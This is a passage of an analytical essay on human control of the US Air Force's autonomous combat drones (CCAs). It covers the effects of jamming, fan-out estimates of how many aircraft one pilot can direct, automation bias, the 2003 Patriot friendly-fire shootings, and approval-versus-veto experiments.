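The Senate committee's draft would also require systems to have methods for intervening in or terminating an attack, as well as fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. A system that continued an attack while its link was jammed might not meet these requirements, though the Air Force could argue that an automatic time limit is a method of termination. If Congress wants to prevent attacks that no one can call off, it would have to address lost links directly in the final text.

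### Why jamming encourages delegation

If a weapon needs a working link at the moment of attack, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, which may be much cheaper than shooting it down. Designers can respond by having onboard software carry out the last part of the attack. Once that software can recognise a target well enough to follow it without help, letting it look for a similar one is a fairly small technical step but a much larger change in human control, because the software then picks the target.

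Some weapons already in use can keep operating after they lose their link, without taking the choice of target entirely away from people. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small drone that flies around until it has a target, then crashes into it). A person piloted it for most of the flight, but it could pursue a selected target even after the link failed. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters that could adjust their flight after losing the signal and pick out targets with onboard computer vision. Operators still chose the final groups of targets on their screens.

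Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition, appears to go further. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it belongs in the last row of the table, unless its crews restrict it to targets they chose in advance.

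This account comes from Russia's enemy, which may know the hardware well from wreckage but would have more trouble learning how Russian crews use it. The drone's ability to select a target doesn't show how often it has done so, or how often it chose correctly. There is a similar dispute about the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. A 2021 UN report described its use against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputed. From outside, a drone finishing a human's attack after losing its link can look just like one that chose the target itself, and only its orders and onboard records would show which it was.

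Jamming does not always lead to more autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine have also flown small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so their pilots keep control until impact. A jet can't trail a cable, but it has options that a small drone lacks. It flies high enough to keep line of sight to other aircraft over long distances. It can also carry directional antennas, which are harder to jam, or relay messages through a third aircraft.

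Jamming in Ukraine has clearly given designers reason to let a drone finish an attack after its link fails. The V2U is a warning that some designers will also let the drone choose its target, but it is weaker evidence for CCAs because it is a single-use weapon and a poor guide to how well such software would identify aircraft. A CCA has to tell fighters from airliners and enemy fighters from friendly ones, sometimes of the same model. It can also return with its missiles unfired and fly again, an option designers don't have with a loitering munition on its final dive.

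## How many aircraft can one person direct?

The supervisor who had two minutes and forty seconds to judge an unidentified jet was directing only one CCA. If there had been four, a second CCA could have reported a different unidentified jet while the supervisor was still thinking about the first. The number of aircraft one person directs therefore affects how much thought they can give each decision.

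The US Air Force has not published how many CCAs it expects one person to manage. In December 2026, Trevithick wrote that the number was "not entirely clear" and that past proposals ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. In the published flight tests, F-22 pilots have directed only one uncrewed aircraft at a time.

### The US figures

| Date | Who gave the figure | CCAs per fighter | Basis |
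|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Air Force leaders, including Frank Kendall | Two to five | Early planning |
| Late 2022 | Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank | Six or seven | Its own recommendation |
| March 2023 | Kendall | At least two | Assumption for sizing the fleet |
| September 2024 | Kendall | More than three to five | Not stated |
| September 2024 | John Clark, Lockheed Martin | Four to eight | A control station shown to reporters |
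| January 2025 | Major General Joseph Kunkel | "Bigger than we thought", exact number classified | Tests and simulations |
| January 2025 | Jim Taiclet, Lockheed Martin | Up to eight | Company claim |
| October 2026 | Air Force test with an F-22 | One | Flight |

The planned fleet of 1,000 assumes two aircraft per fighter, the lowest planning figure. Rosenberg reports in *Aiming high* that Kendall's calculation used 500 fighters, 200 of a planned new type and 300 F-35s. Kendall called the total "somewhat arbitrary" and said it was not an inventory objective. Planners needed a figure to use when considering training ranges, maintenance and the organisation of units. Defense Daily's *USAF Examining ‘Trade Space’ for Number of CCAs* reports that Kendall also set a planning number of up to five per fighter, while the program office examined a range of options.

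The ratio of CCAs to fighters purchased is a poor guide to how many CCAs one pilot will direct at once. Suppose a wing has 20 fighters and 40 CCAs. If all the fighters take off but half the CCAs are under repair or in crates, each pilot has one. If all 40 CCAs take off and only five pilots supervise them, each pilot has eight. Kendall's calculation also left out F-22 pilots and any supervisors in larger aircraft or on the ground.

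Officials' estimates have since gone up. In September 2024, Kendall said he had started with three to five CCAs per crewed aircraft and that the Air Force was now discussing "bigger numbers" (Rosenberg 2024, *AFA 2024*). Four months later Kunkel, by then the service's director of force design, said tests and simulations supported larger ratios than the service had expected. He credited "simple autonomy, simple algorithms, a little bit of AI sprinkled in" with reducing pilots' workload (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*).

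This is surprising, since a pilot with more aircraft would seem to need more sophisticated software. Perhaps simple behaviour is easier to predict, so pilots don't have to check it as often. But Kunkel gave no results, and outsiders can't tell whether the pilots in those simulations were judging targets or mostly moving aircraft around.

Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control up to eight autonomous drones, and that the company had shown this to the Air Force secretary. In October 2024 he had said that Lockheed had developed a pod to let the F-35 control CCAs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*. Clark described technology to help a pilot who is also flying a fighter "interact with four to eight CCAs" effectively.

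Lockheed had a commercial reason to talk about large numbers, because it had missed out on the first batch of CCAs and was preparing to bid for the second. "Control" might mean only that the F-35's radios and software can send orders to eight aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* describes flights in which a pilot used a touchscreen to command AI-controlled aircraft from another aircraft, and a separate demonstration of an interface for directing several drones from a single-seat fighter. Both are good evidence that the equipment works, but not that a pilot can make sound decisions for eight aircraft in combat.

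### Cropsey's warning about data

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey was much less confident than Kunkel had been. Speaking about operators in general at I/ITSEC, a military simulation and training conference, he said that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming their ability to do everything asked of them in real time. He then said of CCAs that the Air Force risked "drowning people in the data once we get it all connected".

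Cropsey and Kunkel may have meant different parts of the job. Giving orders to CCAs can become easier while making sense of their reports becomes harder, because each extra aircraft brings another set of sensors. Cropsey was also warning about future operations and did not cite a test. Still, he is a senior acquisition official who spoke almost two years after Kunkel, and he evidently did not think the workload problem was solved.

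His remedy was an interface like a smartphone's, complicated inside but simple to use. Decisions about where to point and what to shoot should be "largely intuitive" for the person in the fight. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* describes the same ambition. Helfrich had noticed that experienced pilots wanted less data, and the article links this preference to repeated practice in virtual environments.

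A simple display makes sense for directing aircraft movements, but one for lethal decisions is harder to design because someone has to choose which evidence to leave out. For example, a red symbol marked "hostile" is quick to understand, but the pilot may need to know that the software based that label on one weak radar return. Pilots who learned to do without such details in a simulator might want them when real contacts are less clear.

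### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one person can direct before performance falls. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably without attention. The formula is:

FO = NT/IT + 1

The number of aircraft one person can direct, called the fan-out (FO), equals NT/IT + 1. Neglect time (NT) is how long an aircraft can operate without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor spends on it each time it needs attention. While one aircraft operates unattended for NT seconds, the supervisor can deal with NT/IT others. The 1 counts the aircraft that the supervisor has just left.

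One person can direct more aircraft if each aircraft needs attention less often or each interaction is shorter. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, developed the related idea of neglect tolerance to work out how much free time a robot and its interface leave for managing other robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure fan-out and then used the equation to calculate the effort of each interaction. This helps because much of that effort is thinking, which an observer can't easily time.

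The formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each aircraft as soon as it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that a model also has to include waiting times, which could lead to a system failure. Adding a waiting time, WT, gives:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a student presentation at MIT (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), lists three sources of waiting. An aircraft waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, is busy with other aircraft, or has yet to respond to a new situation. Interaction time already includes most of the problem-solving, so wait time (WT) here means the time an aircraft spends in the queue and the delay before the operator notices it needs attention.

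With invented but plausible times, the formula gives these results:

| Situation | NT | IT | WT | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, no waiting | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 0 | 60/15 + 1 = 5 |
| Patrol, with waiting | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 60/30 + 1 = 3 |
| Combat, no waiting | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 0 | 15/15 + 1 = 2 |
| Combat, with waiting | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15/30 + 1 = 1.5, so one |

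The same pilot could direct five aircraft of the same type on a quiet patrol but only one in a fight, so a ratio such as 5:1 is incomplete without a description of what the aircraft are doing.

More automation can shorten the waits but doesn't remove them. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a report for Boeing, examines ways to shorten them. Cummings and Mitchell looked at management by exception, which is highly automated and has the operator step in only when something needs changing. It should reduce queues and interactions, but delays in the operator's awareness of the situation still cut the estimated capacity by 36% compared with a model that had no waiting.

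A cut of that size would reduce five aircraft to about three. This result is relevant to veto supervision, which is a form of management by exception. A supervisor who only has to cancel bad shots still needs time to notice that a shot is about to happen.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, but requests for attention tend to arrive together in combat. Suppose three CCAs meet the same enemy formation and each requests approval to fire. If each decision takes fifteen seconds, the third CCA waits thirty seconds before the pilot looks at its request. At 900 kilometres an hour, it flies 7.5 kilometres in that time. An average over the whole mission would hide this delay.

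It also treats the vehicles' tasks as independent. CCAs in a formation have to keep clear of one another, share sensor data and avoid firing at the same target, so a problem with one can create work on the others. Coordination between the aircraft can also reduce the pilot's work if their software resolves such conflicts without the pilot's input.

Fan-out measures time, not the quality of decisions, which is a more serious weakness for questions of human control. If a pilot approves every request after two seconds without checking it, IT falls from fifteen seconds to two, and the formula gives a fan-out of 31 on patrol. A designer who wanted a high ratio could get one by making approval too easy. For the result to mean much, "acceptable performance" has to account for the pilot's mistakes about targets, which are harder to count than late turns.

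The pilot also has to fly the fighter, watch for missiles and talk to the rest of the formation. In the patrol example without waiting, each CCA takes up fifteen seconds in every seventy-five, or 20% of the pilot's time, so five CCAs leave no time for that other work.

### Experiments with missiles and swarms

An experiment with 42 US Navy personnel tested some of these limits. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous missiles in flight on a two-screen simulator and redirected them to urgent targets, while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. The researchers compared this with air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft performed worse than those handling 10 or 11. They concluded that performance is likely to fall sharply once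 a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

Participants made decisions about lethal weapons by choosing which missile went to which target. But the scenario seems to have supplied the targets without requiring participants to work out whether an unknown contact was an airliner. Participants also sat at a desk. A missile needs little help in flight and doesn't have to return, so a limit of about 12 missiles is probably too high for CCAs.

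The 70% threshold is more useful. If each CCA takes 20% of a person's time, a supervisor with nothing else to do could direct three before reaching it. A fighter pilot who already spends half the time flying and fighting would have only 20% left below the threshold, enough for one. These figures depend on the invented times above, and better software could improve them considerably. Still, they show why Clark's point about pilots having to fly their own aircraft matters.

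Much larger numbers come from OFFSET, a DARPA program on swarms of small air and ground robots in cities. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, an OFFSET system that a team tested at five urban training ranges over four years. One of the last field experiments, FX-6, was meant to test whether one operator could command more than 150 autonomous vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. The team wrote that by the later experiments it had the experience to field large swarms consistently, giving them objectives for the whole mission.

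One person might manage so many robots because the orders set the swarm's task and did not steer each robot. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) explains one such method, which researchers brought to an earlier OFFSET trial. The user enters a virtual-reality view of the area and marks regions of interest on a touch-sensitive tablet. Each robot then keeps choosing movements that bring the swarm's time in each place closer to the user's priorities. If the user gives one district twice the priority of another, the swarm should spend about twice as long there. If one robot breaks down, the others can fill in.

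The researchers had not yet tested how much mental effort this saves, but they planned to have a user manage the swarm while working on another task, which would more closely resemble a fighter pilot's position. Neither account describes a person deciding, robot by robot, whether to kill someone. Small robots in a mock city can usually stop and wait for instructions without much danger, but a jet can only circle, and an enemy fighter will keep maneuvering while the jet's supervisor catches up.

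### Simulations with fighter pilots

More recent tests have used people who might direct CCAs. Naval Aviation News (2026) reported in April that F-35 pilots had used touchscreen tablets to control several CCAs in the US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment, in missions that included precision-guided missiles. The event demonstrated tactics but did not compare how well the same pilots performed with two, four or eight aircraft.

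Kendall, by then out of office, said in July 2026 that pilots with CCAs were soundly beating pilots without them in simulators, and "not losing any manned fighters", according to Defense News (2026). In these exercises, people in simulated cockpits see simulated threats and friendly aircraft on their sensors and fight a battle together. Kendall also recalled asking why the crews developing CCA tactics weren't more resistant to the idea, and a young fighter pilot answering that the aircraft were going to save their lives.

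These results suggest that CCAs are worth having. They are weaker evidence about how many one person should direct, because a side with more missiles and decoys could win even if its pilots were overloaded and sometimes shot at the wrong contact. To find the right number, researchers would have to vary the number of CCAs against the same enemy and count friendly-fire incidents, misidentifications and late decisions as well as victories. Such an experiment would need many trials, and Kendall argues for simulators because they allow many more trials than flying does. The Air Force may already have run it, since Kunkel cited simulations and then declined to give the number.

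### Calling plays

One way to direct more aircraft is to give them a plan as a group, as a quarterback in American football does by calling a play the team has practised. In a play called "screen", for example, four CCAs might spread out in front of the fighter, keep their radars off and report any contact. The pilot picks the play and an area, and the software assigns the positions.

Suppose a pilot needs fifteen seconds to give one CCA an order and twenty seconds to order a group of four to "screen," and that a single aircraft or a group can then go sixty seconds without attention. The formula treats the group as one vehicle, so the fan-out is 60/20 + 1, or four groups, which makes sixteen aircraft. If the same pilot directed aircraft individually, the limit would be 60/15 + 1, or five, without making any of them wait for orders.

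U.S. Air Force slides describe CCAs as "battle managed" in teams rather than "flown", with the controller giving commands based on intent and then monitoring the result. Anduril's demonstration with brevity codes worked similarly.

The advantage lasts only while the play fits the situation. If two of the four CCAs in the screen meet an enemy and a third has a failing engine, the pilot may have to break up the group and deal with each aircraft separately. The fan-out then drops just when the pilot is busiest. Plays also work best if the pilot knows exactly what each one includes. A pilot who remembers that "screen" keeps the radars off, but forgets that it lets the aircraft turn them on after detecting a missile, could be surprised by a correct response.

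### Adding people

A second person can help more than the formula might suggest. If a pilot can spend 20% of their time on CCAs and a second crew member can safely spend 70%, together they can direct four, while the pilot alone could direct only one. The second person doesn't have to pilot the aircraft, which is also the advantage of the E-7A consoles that Australia has tried.

The F-22 and the F-35 each have only one seat, so their pilots would have to share the work with people in other aircraft or on the ground. The Air Force slides show several controllers with different roles during one mission: maintenance staff launch the CCA, air traffic controllers or monitored software handle it near the airfield, command centres keep track of the whole force, and crews in several types of aircraft can direct it in combat. This would spare the fighter pilot much routine work but would help less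 during the minutes when several CCAs find targets.

Splitting the work also has drawbacks, because the crew members have to talk to one another and each may assume that the other has checked a target. Research on teams of robot operators suggests giving people specialised roles and some spare time, because teams with time to spare can outperform teams that work near their limit. An air force short of crews may be reluctant to pay for people who seem to have little to do on a quiet patrol.

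Control could also move to a command centre. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* argues for command-centre control when a mission depends on concentrating forces, and for cockpit control when it depends on reacting quickly. In its example, F-35s with CCAs are hunting enemy fighters when a commander learns that other enemies are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The F-35 pilots would probably not know about this threat, but the command centre could send the CCAs to protect the aircraft while the F-35s continue their mission at greater risk.

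Control from the centre works well for moving CCAs between missions, because the order can wait a few seconds and staff there can see more of the battle. It looks weaker for approving individual shots, because the radio link is even longer and the operator even busier than with control from an E-7A. CSIS also worries that pilots whose CCAs can't respond to changes on their own would have to manage more information than anyone can process under physical stress and fear.

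### Why judging targets is harder to scale

Plays and extra automation help a supervisor much more with moving aircraft than with deciding whether to fire. The order "Cover this area" can apply to four aircraft or forty, since software can work out the spacing, and a supervisor who sends a patrol to the wrong place can often redirect it. A decision to fire depends on facts about a particular target, such as what it is, what it is doing and who is nearby, and nobody can reverse it after the missile hits.

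The number of these decisions depends more on the number of targets than on the number of CCAs. If eight CCAs face one flight of four enemy fighters, a pilot might make a single judgment about the flight and let the software divide up the shots. Extra CCAs could make that judgment easier, because sensors looking from several directions should give better evidence than a single sensor. But CCAs spread over a larger area will also find more separate contacts, and each needs its own identification.

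If eight CCAs each find a different contact within a few seconds, and the pilot needs fifteen seconds to judge each one, the last decision comes after two minutes. If the pilot must approve every shot, some targets will escape or fire first. The pilot could spend seven seconds on each contact instead, but would be more likely to accept the software's mistakes. Or the pilot could approve the engagement in advance, as in BAE's simulated kill box, which was partly meant to reduce the pilot's workload.

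A higher ratio therefore pushes air forces to use pre-approved engagements, even if nobody intends to give the software more authority. They could reduce that pressure by setting separate limits on how many aircraft a person directs and how many that person approves shots for. For example, a pilot might lead eight CCAs on patrol but approve shots for only two at a time, while the others hold fire or pass to a supervisor in an E-7. The supervisor would need time to learn what those aircraft had been tracking. Changing the number of aircraft under one person's direction during a mission may also create problems, and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines how such changes affect that person.

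## Do supervisors catch the machine's mistakes when time is short?

Suppose, for illustration, that a CCA and an enemy fighter are closing at a combined 600 metres a second. The CCA's software identifies the fighter at 100 kilometres, and the supervisor has to decide before the CCA reaches its launch point at 60 kilometres. The aircraft cover those 40 kilometres in about 67 seconds. If four CCAs each propose a different target at once, the supervisor has about 17 seconds for each. If the supervisor is also a pilot who needs half that time to fly their own fighter, they have about eight seconds for each target.

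| Version of the example | Time before launch | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four targets, as above | 67 seconds | 17 seconds |
| The pilot spends half the time flying | 33 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Software identifies the targets at 140 kilometres | 133 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Software identifies the targets at 70 kilometres | 17 seconds | 4 seconds |
| The pilot judges the four targets as one flight | 67 seconds | 67 seconds |

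Better sensors help only if they identify targets from farther away, since a radar may detect an aircraft long before anyone can tell what it is. Planning can reduce how much the pilot has to check in the time available. If a pilot normally spends ten seconds per contact checking that it isn't a friendly aircraft returning home, planners can save most of that time by routing returning aircraft around the area.

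A supervisor with seventeen seconds has plenty of time to press a button but may not have enough to notice that the software has mislabelled a contact, especially if they don't expect an error.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two common forms. In errors of omission, people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them. In errors of commission, they follow a machine's wrong directions, sometimes despite contradictory evidence.

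Complacency is a loss of vigilance. A supervisor whose software has been right for months may stop checking the display and miss the one contact the software mislabels. Someone with automation bias may study the display closely and still believe the label. Suppose the software marks a jet climbing along a civil air route as hostile. A complacent pilot never looks at the route, while a biased one sees it and approves the shot anyway. An alarm might regain the complacent pilot's attention, but the biased pilot would probably take it as further proof of a threat.

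Drawing on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on US Army air defence, Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that long periods of success make operators complacent, and that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

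Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come more from how people use it and over-rely on it than from the technology itself. This is plausible for a CCA that needs human approval before each shot. It fits a pre-approved engagement less well, because there may be no one checking how the aircraft has classified the target when it fires.

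### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Some of the best-documented failures of this kind involve the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew's display in Kuwait showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system had misidentified a British Tornado jet descending towards its base.

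According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew that shot down the jet had about a minute to decide whether to fire. When the jet did not answer a friend-or-foe signal, they fired and killed both airmen on board. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British board of inquiry found a long list of causes:

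- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, when the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's friend-or-foe system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning.
- The battery had no codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of friendly traffic.
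- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules of engagement. The two inquiries' findings are compatible, since a crew can follow its training and rules and still make a fatal mistake.

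On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. Accounts of how this happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

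In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile track. After the Tornado shooting, batteries had begun keeping their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. When the false track appeared, a battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer had forgotten or never known, so the order triggered a launch. The missile's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

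In both accounts, several people could have caught the error, but none did. Central Command's version also gives a reason to be cautious about corroboration, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software may agree only because they share a weakness. The same might be true of four CCAs running the same mission software.

Sources also disagree about how much say the Patriot crews had. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a veto arrangement in which operators had about 15 seconds to overrule the computer. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British account of the Tornado shooting, in which the Patriot crew had a minute and launched the missile, fits approval better than veto. If that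 is right, the shooting that killed the Tornado's crew happened under something close to shot-by-shot approval, the strictest arrangement that air forces might use for CCAs.

### Why a rare error can still mislead a crew

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

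With so many friendly aircraft, even very accurate software can raise a lot of false alarms. If it mistook just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties, alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew correctly told that the software was 99.99% accurate with friendly aircraft could still be badly misled about how to respond to an alarm. The same arithmetic applies to a CCA patrolling airspace full of friendly and civil traffic, where the most useful figure is the share of "hostile" labels that are correct.

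Patriot's crews had little chance to learn that the system misclassified aircraft. Hawley (2007) notes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had already shown the problem, but that training did not cover it. Two of the eleven US Patriot engagements in the war (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited training.

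### How closely a CCA resembles Patriot

A CCA's supervisor would probably face several of the same problems. Software would classify the contact, the supervisor might have about a minute to decide, and jamming could cut off other sources of information, much as the missing equipment did in Kuwait. A fighter pilot supervising a CCA would also have to fly their own aircraft, unlike the Patriot crew.

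But the Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit them, while a CCA's supervisor may be far from the danger and can sometimes accept losing the aircraft. A CCA can also move to get a better look at a contact, and its supervisor may be able to compare its report with the fighter's own radar. Modern recognition software may also be much better than Patriot's was in 2003, but its remaining mistakes could be harder to catch because supervisors would see so few of them.

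Patriot is therefore good evidence that trained people can approve a wrong target when they have a minute to think, but we can't use it to estimate how often a CCA's supervisor would do so.

### Experiments with approval and veto

In a 2002 experiment in which one person directed up to four simulated aircraft, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval with veto, the more automated arrangement. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, approval gave the best performance scores and situation awareness, and participants trusted the system most under it.

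In a later experiment, Mitchell and colleagues asked each participant to manage four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit, and compared four levels of automated help. Veto supervision performed best on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets. An air force might therefore choose veto supervision for its overall score, but not if it cared most about avoiding friendly fire.

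The results may differ because the tasks differed. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues accept that a veto system can help with scheduling drones' tasks, but consider it dangerous in military command, where much is uncertain and people are more likely to accept the automation's decision without checking it. For a CCA, this suggests that software could change a patrol route unless the pilot objects, but should need the pilot's approval to fire.

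Requiring operators to approve a machine's plan doesn't ensure that they think about it. In experiments by Dunlap and colleagues, also summarised in that review, operators could accept or reject plans from four, six or eight simulated combat drones, or submit their own. The plans were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, the drones destroyed more things that were not targets.

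People do sometimes check the machine's answers. In an experiment reported in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), participants planned routes for one or three drones with an imperfect decision aid. They took longer when the level of automation was high because they spent time verifying the aid's answers. Supervisors should do this, but it would use up much of a 17-second budget.

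Workload probably explains part of the difference. Cummings and Mitchell found that when workload was low, operators' ways of working held up fairly well across different levels of automated help. In related research on combat drones, performance fell under high workload. An air force that tests supervisors on quiet patrols could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

None of these simulations reproduces a fighter pilot's job, and participants knew that no one would die if they made a mistake. The simulations are more useful for comparing approval and veto than for predicting how many errors a pilot would miss.

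### Does knowing more about AI help?

A simple task allows much larger samples. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) sets out a theory of how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it in national security decisions. In the version published in 2024, they tested the theory on a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did an identification task with advice from a human or an AI.

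People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. Companies that call their software "fully autonomous" might therefore influence how much pilots rely on it.

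The participants were members of the public, so the study can't show how a trained pilot would behave after hundreds of hours with one system. But it suggests that a short introductory course could be risky if it teaches pilots enough to trust the software but not enough to know where it fails.

Horowitz (2026), writing about AI and nuclear stability, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people learn about AI and gain experience with it. But Patriot seemed to the Army to work well in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley argues that this success led to complacency and unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, so experience probably helps most when it includes the machine's failures.

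### When the machine is right and the people are wrong

Removing automation would not remove the errors. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that their ship's system had correctly shown climbing. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. Kahn and colleagues point out that the US Navy had organised its crews to favour human judgment over the automated system, much the opposite of the Army's approach to Patriot. The crew might not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted the system more.

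The US Air Force has more recent evidence from its DASH experiments, in which AI tools and military staff drew up options for attacks. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment, staff using traditional methods produced three options in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all of the AI's options would have worked. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* describes the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

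The third experiment was more favourable to AI. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the options from people, who typically took around 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) noted that the people were military professionals, but that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario and that the 97% figure came from the best of several tools. The comparison therefore somewhat favoured the AI tools, though the gap is large enough that they might well have won a fairer one.

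The results are a problem for human oversight because a reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a tool proposes 100 plans, of which 97 are good. A reviewer who rejects two of the three bad plans but also five of the good ones makes six errors, while approving every plan would have made three. The review is still worthwhile if approving a bad plan does far more harm than rejecting a good one. That is usually true of decisions to fire, so the case for human approval is stronger there than in planning, which is what DASH tested.

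When software produces plans quickly, checking them also becomes the bottleneck. In the second experiment, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and a person who spent one minute on each would need five hours to check the solutions to a single problem. In practice, staff would look at the few that the software ranked highest and might never see a good option ranked lower. The published results compare the speed and quality of plans but don't report how often staff caught a bad one, which matters more for a CCA's supervisor.

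### Kendall's argument about speed

Frank Kendall warned in 2023 that a side with a human in the loop will lose. Whether that is true depends on how long approval takes. Software can match a missile to a target in a fraction of a second, while a person needs several seconds at best. If two equal sides identify each other at the same moment and only one waits for approval, the other may fire first, and the pilot who waited may have to dodge a missile before launching one. If the aircraft are approaching each other at a combined 600 metres a second, a fifteen-second wait brings them nine kilometres closer.

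But approval delays a shot only if the pilot is still deciding when the CCA comes within range. In the opening example, a pilot who needs 15 seconds per target can judge four in 60 seconds, seven seconds before the CCA could fire. A fifth target would take the total to 75 seconds and delay a shot. Kendall's argument is therefore strongest when there are many targets or the software identifies them late, and much weaker when a pilot can see a small group coming from far away.

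The case for automation is also strong in missile defence. In 2003 Patriot crews had to detect and engage some short-range Iraqi missiles within roughly 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association. Even Hawley, who is sceptical of automation in most air defence, accepts that people could not cope with a mass ballistic missile attack if they had to control each step.

Firing quickly at the wrong target can also lose a fight. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often took too long to stop ballistic missiles, and in Hawley's view the restriction took Patriot out of the fight. If saving fifteen seconds led a CCA to shoot down a friendly fighter, similar restrictions could cost that side the use of its whole fleet.

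If Kendall is also right that people who intervene will lose, pilots who believe this will hardly ever stop the machine, so supervision by veto will offer very little protection. Air forces would then have to choose between approving shots early enough and setting limits in advance.

### What might reduce over-reliance

Requiring a supervisor's approval, rather than only allowing a veto, has the best experimental support. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's results favor it, and in the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, friendly targets were destroyed under veto. Approval is also safer when a pilot is distracted, because the aircraft doesn't fire if the pilot does nothing. But supervisors can approve out of habit, as Dunlap's operators did, so approval works best alongside measures that give them the time and a reason to check.

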